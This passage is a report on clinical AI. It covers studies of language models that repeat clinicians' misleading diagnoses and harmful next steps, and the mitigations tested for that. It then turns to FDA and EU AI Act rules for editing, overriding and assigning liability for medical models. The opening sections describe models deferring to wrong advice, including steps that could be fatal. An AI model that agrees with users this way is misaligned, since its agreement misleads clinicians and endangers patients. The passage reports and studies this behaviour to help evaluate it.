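The models often repeated the expert's diagnoses. The share of answers with at least three of them rose from 65.8% to 93.5% when the models were shown the expert's opinion. On six other cases, with opinions written by 28 real clinicians, the equivalent figure for GPT-4o rose from 8.3% to 79.4%. A clinician could easily mistake this agreement for independent support.

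### Harmful next steps

Clinicians rated 246 of the misleading next steps by how much harm they could cause. The table shows the average share that the models repeated.

| Possible harm | Repeated in at least one of 20 runs | Repeated in more than half |
|---|---|---|
| Mild | 58.4% | 21.8% |
| Moderate | 54.6% | 23.0% |
| Severe | 41.0% | 9.7% |
| Death | 32.1% | 5.3% |

Lopez and colleagues propose running a model many times and keeping only the recommendations that appear in more than half of the runs. They report that this removes 58% to 84% of the repeated harmful steps, depending on severity, and keeps 73% of the expert's helpful ones.

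Those percentages overstate the benefit to a doctor who would otherwise ask only once. A step that appears in two of 20 runs counts as repeated in the first column, but she would have only a 10% chance of seeing it in a single run. A step that appears in 12 runs would pass the filter, which would raise her chance of seeing it from 60% to nearly 100%.

Some of the repeated steps may not have come from the clinician. Gemini 3 Pro with high reasoning gave 39.0% of the mildly harmful steps at least once, but misleading advice raised its overall overlap with the harmful steps by at most about half a percentage point, so it probably would have given many of them without the advice. The advice clearly mattered for GPT-4o, whose overlap rose by 34.2 points.

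Changing the instructions also helped. The researchers told three models that the user was inexperienced, added a statement that the clinician was unsure of her reasoning, or did both. These changes largely restored the accuracy lost to misleading advice and kept the gains from expert advice. The share of moderately harmful steps that appeared in more than half of the runs fell from 24.2% to 1.2%.

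The results for the most dangerous steps were less convincing. The share of potentially fatal steps that appeared at least once fell only from 29.6% to 23.5%, and for GPT-5 one set of instructions raised it from 40.7% to 51.9%. The percentages are consistent with a total of 27 such steps, so the GPT-5 increase would be three steps. A hospital could still sensibly add the statement of uncertainty to every question, since this takes almost no effort and doctors who are confidently wrong won't add it themselves.

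### How much a model's agreement is worth

Lopez and colleagues also had a simulated clinician argue with the models. The clinician argued for the right diagnosis when a model had chosen the wrong one, and for a plausible wrong diagnosis when the model had chosen correctly.

These results can be used to estimate how much a model's agreement should reassure a doctor. Suppose she and the model disagree and one of them is right, with each equally likely to be. If the model switches to her diagnosis with probability $a$ when she is right and $b$ when she is wrong, the chance that she is right after it switches is $a/(a+b)$.

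| Model | Switched when the clinician was right | Switched when the clinician was wrong | Chance the clinician is right after a switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100.0% | 99.6% | 50% |
| GPT-4o | 100.0% | 97.0% | 51% |
| Qwen3 80B, without reasoning | 93.5% | 74.6% | 56% |
| Qwen3 80B, with reasoning | 11.9% | 6.6% | 64% |
| GPT-5, without reasoning | 86.4% | 45.7% | 65% |
| GPT-5, with reasoning | 26–28% | 6–7% | about 80% |

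The last column is only a rough guide, because the two rates come from different cases. It still shows that agreement from GPT-4o or Llama was almost no evidence that the doctor was right. GPT-5's agreement was much stronger evidence when it reasoned first, but it then rejected nearly three-quarters of correct arguments, so when it kept its original answer, that was only weak evidence that the doctor was wrong.

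Giving reasons for a wrong diagnosis also changed how often the models accepted it, but in opposite directions. GPT-5 without reasoning accepted 45.7% of wrong diagnoses when the clinician gave reasons and 16.5% when the clinician gave none. Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended reasoning accepted 42.9% with reasons and 73.9% without.

Developers have since released newer models, so these rates shouldn't be used to judge current ones. The differences between models and settings were so large that a hospital would need to repeat the test on the exact version it uses. It should also measure both kinds of switching, since a model that rejects all advice would also reject bad advice.

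### Keeping an independent opinion

A second opinion is useful because two people, or a person and a model, may make different mistakes. Suppose a doctor misses 10 diagnoses in 100 and a model misses 20. If their mistakes are unrelated, both miss the same diagnosis in only two cases. If the model always adopts the doctor's view, both miss it in ten. In practice the benefit of independence is smaller, because some cases are hard for both, but it disappears entirely if the model follows every correction.

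The more findings a radiologist replaces in a concept bottleneck model, the more the prediction depends on her own reading. The corrected prediction may well be more accurate than the original, but she shouldn't treat its agreement with her as confirmation of that reading. The same applies when clinicians correct a model through remarks or arguments.

For models that readily agree with the clinician, Lopez and colleagues recommend asking for the model's diagnoses before entering the clinician's. This keeps her view from influencing the model, but the model's mistakes may then influence her, and the heat-map experiment with biased models showed that clinicians can be poor at resisting such mistakes. It would be safer for her to record her own view first, without giving it to the model, and then see the model's answer. She should compare the two herself, since Lopez and colleagues warn that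 a model asked to combine them may shift its answer towards hers. The software could also keep the original prediction on the screen beside the corrected one.

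## What US and EU rules require when a medical model is changed

In both the United States and the European Union, overriding a sepsis alert is ordinary use of the model, but editing the model may require a new assessment first. While an override affects one patient, an edit by the hospital may mean that every later patient gets a prediction from software that nobody outside the hospital has checked.

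### Planning changes in advance in the United States

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorises medical devices, including much of the software that predicts or diagnoses disease. A manufacturer must normally file a new submission before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness, or before making a major change to its intended use.

A predetermined change control plan lets FDA review some of these changes before the maker carries them out. If FDA authorises the plan along with the device, the maker can make the planned changes without another submission. Congress wrote this arrangement into law in 2022. FDA's recommendations for AI devices, which are not binding, are in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). The current version, from August 2025, replaced FDA's December 2024 version, which describes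 the three parts of a plan in detail:

1. The description of modifications lists each planned change and the reason for it. It specifies whether software or people will make the change, how often, and whether every copy of the device will change in the same way. If copies at different hospitals will change differently, the maker also describes the local conditions that justify this.
2. The modification protocol explains how the maker will manage data, retrain the model, test it and release the update. The maker sets the pass mark for each test in advance.
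3. The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the maker will limit the risks.

The 2025 version still distinguishes automatic changes from manual ones and global changes from local ones, according to Mondaq's *FDA issues guidance on AI for medical devices*.

FDA recommends that a plan include only a few specific changes that the maker can test, such as retraining on new data of the same kind or accepting images from a new make of scanner. The device must keep its intended use.

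If a change isn't in the plan, the maker uses the ordinary rules to determine whether it needs a new submission. If a planned change is made but the model fails a test, the maker will likely need a new submission before releasing the change. Rewriting the plan also generally requires a new submission. A maker that ignores its plan risks legal action, including seizure of the device.

### Flattening a fever curve

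Suppose the FDA has authorised a child sepsis model like the one that physicians edited with GAM Changer. A hospital's physicians notice that the predicted risk dips between 103 and 104°F, and they want to flatten the dip.

If physicians report a curve that looks wrong and the maker edits it, a predetermined change control plan could cover the change if it describes the change specifically enough. The maker can test "Flatten the temperature curve above 103°F wherever risk falls as temperature rises," but "Let physicians correct curves that look wrong" is too vague to test. FDA's examples of changes mostly involve new data or new inputs, and redrawing a curve by hand involves neither, but FDA doesn't present its list as complete.

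A maker that already suspects a dip could also remove it before applying for authorisation. Plans are therefore least useful for the unexpected errors that physicians are well placed to find, such as the one involving the changed blood-clotting test in Münster. Without a plan, the maker must judge whether the edit could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. The edit probably could, since it is meant to change which feverish children set off an alarm.

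The rules are less clear if the hospital edits its own copy of the model. FDA wrote its recommendations for manufacturers, and the authorised plan belongs to the manufacturer. A federal regulation exempts licensed practitioners from registering as manufacturers if they alter devices solely for use in their own practice. That exemption might cover a doctor who adjusts a tool for her own patients, but it probably doesn't cover a model used by hundreds of her colleagues.

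The edit would be hard to test properly, whoever makes it. FDA expects test data to be independent of the training data and generally to come from other hospitals, which would help to detect local shortcuts. But the physician who edited the original curve suspected that the dip exists because some children's treatment came too late to count in the data. If so, other hospitals' records may have the same gap, and the test would need a label that doesn't depend on early treatment, such as a diagnosis of sepsis within 48 hours.

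Testing the edit would also require many patients. If 4% of the 26,564 children in the original data had a temperature in this range, and 3% of those had sepsis, there would be about 1,060 children and 32 cases. If the edited model caught 80% of the cases, the 95% confidence interval would run from roughly 66% to 94%, so one hospital's records could hardly show that the edit had helped. GAM Changer's edit history would record who flattened the curve and why, but not whether the change improved the model's predictions.

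### Overriding one prediction under the EU's AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, classes AI as high-risk if it is, or is a safety component of, a medical device that EU device rules require an outside body to assess. Most software that informs diagnosis or treatment falls into this category.

Under Article 14, the provider (usually the maker) must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it while it is in use. These people must be able to understand its limits, watch for malfunctions, stay aware of the danger of relying on it too much, and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse the output, or stop the system.

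Under the Act, a doctor should therefore be able to ignore a sepsis alert, or to correct a finding if the system was built to recalculate only the current patient's prediction. But Article 14 doesn't give her a right to change the evidence the model uses. A system could plausibly comply with an override button and a list of contribution scores that nobody can edit.

Being able to override a model also protects patients only if clinicians notice when its predictions are wrong, and the experiment with deliberately biased models suggests that they often don't.

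### Feedback loops and substantial modification

Under Article 15, providers of systems that keep learning after they go on the market must eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. For example, a sepsis alert may prompt a doctor to treat a child who doesn't have sepsis. If the model then retrains with "treated for sepsis" as its label, the false alarm will count as a correct prediction. Clinicians' corrections can create a similar loop if they repeat part of the model's explanation.

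A manual edit is more likely to come under the Act's rules on "substantial modification". A change is substantial if the provider didn't plan for it in the original conformity assessment (the check that a product meets the legal requirements) and it either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. The system then needs a new conformity assessment, even if only the hospital that changed it uses it. For systems that keep learning, changes that the provider planned and documented in the first assessment don't count as substantial. This is similar to the American change plan.

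A hospital that makes a substantial modification becomes the provider of the modified system and takes on a provider's duties. The amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), specifies that the original provider must then share enough technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give the hospital access for testing. Regulators can fine the original provider if it doesn't.

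The original provider can avoid these duties if it has clearly specified that its system must not be changed into a high-risk one. That exception seems meant for systems that were not high-risk to begin with, so the maker of a sepsis model probably couldn't use it.

It isn't obvious whether flattening the fever curve would be a substantial modification. Accuracy is one of the requirements for high-risk systems, so an edit that made predictions much worse for some children could affect compliance. The definition doesn't make clear whether an edit that improves accuracy also "affects" compliance. The hospital wouldn't know whether its edit had improved or worsened accuracy until it tested the model.

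### When the EU rules will apply

The European Union's amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems, with a one-year delay for medical devices. It did not change the wording on human oversight, feedback loops or substantial modification.

| Date | What is due |
|---|---|
| 1 August 2027 | The European Commission's guidelines on combining the Act with product laws such as the device rules |
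| 2 August 2027 | The Commission's decisions on which duties to limit where product laws give equivalent protection |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties start to apply to medical devices |
| 2 August 2030 | Compliance for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

The duties could still become narrower before 2028. The Commission may limit the articles on human oversight, feedback loops and who becomes a provider, among others, but it must not reduce the overall level of protection.

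If a maker lawfully sold the first unit of a model before 2 August 2028, that model is exempt from the high-risk duties until its design changes significantly. Under a recital (introductory note) to the original Act, such a change is equivalent in substance to a substantial modification. Editing a curve could therefore bring an older model under these duties for the first time. Unfortunately, this gives makers and hospitals a reason to leave old models alone even after physicians have found errors in them.

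Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, anyone who modifies a device in a way that may affect its compliance already takes on the manufacturer's obligations, so hospitals are not free to edit models in the meantime.

### Whether the rules ban learning from users

US and EU rules are less strict than Shimaya's claim that training a model on users' feedback "is not allowed for products in clinical use". Shimaya's paper, which presents a method for adjusting one image's features in response to a radiologist, cites a 2024 statement by five radiology societies, but those societies don't make the law.

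FDA's recommendations explicitly cover devices that are updated automatically by software, also known as "continuous learning". FDA is willing to consider plans for such updates, but it calls this an evolving area and suggests that makers set clear limits on what the software may change. EU law also appears to allow learning after sale, since its article on feedback loops would otherwise have little purpose.

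A narrower version of the claim is correct. A product may not learn from its users in ways that significantly affect safety unless someone has assessed those changes. RetainVis would have trouble meeting this condition, because its retraining ignores the effect on other patients. A maker could more easily justify collecting clinicians' corrections, retraining the model at set intervals and releasing each new version only if it passes tests agreed in advance. Clinicians would then have to wait to see the effect of their corrections.

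Shimaya's method avoids the problem by leaving the model's parameters unchanged. But adding it to a product that FDA has already authorised would change how the product calculates a malignancy score after feedback. The maker might therefore need a new submission for the feature, although individual corrections would not require one.

The American rules for language models are less settled. FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on generative AI devices in August and asked for comments. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that the FDA aims to draft advice on generative AI by autumn 2027. The agency also plans to finalise its broader guidance on managing AI devices throughout their use, which has been a draft since January 2025.

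### Who is responsible if an edited model harms a patient

If a hospital edits a sepsis model and the edited version misses a child whom the original would have flagged, neither the AI Act nor FDA's recommendations specify who compensates the family. The AI Act covers who has to document and assess the edited system, and FDA's recommendations concern authorisation.

One relevant EU law is the new Product Liability Directive, which treats software as a product and covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then makes it available or puts it into service, counts as its manufacturer. It is unclear whether a hospital that edits a model and keeps using it has put it into service again.

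The phrase "outside the manufacturer's control" could also cause disputes. If the manufacturer supplied the editing tool, the hospital could argue that the manufacturer expected edits and should have limited them. The manufacturer could reply that it did not control this particular edit. In the US, state law on negligence and defective products would mostly govern such disputes, and the outcome could differ between states.

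A court would probably also want to know whether the edit caused the missed alarm. With an additive model, an expert could run the original and edited versions on the child's data and compare the results exactly, if the hospital had kept both. Hospitals therefore have a legal as well as a medical reason to save every version and record which one assessed each patient.

Scott Gottlieb, a former head of the FDA, argues that Congress should write specific rules for AI that academic medical centres develop and use, according to RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models*. He thinks the law should regulate these models, but not as commercial devices. Congress would then have to decide how much a hospital can change a commercial model before it counts as the hospital's own.
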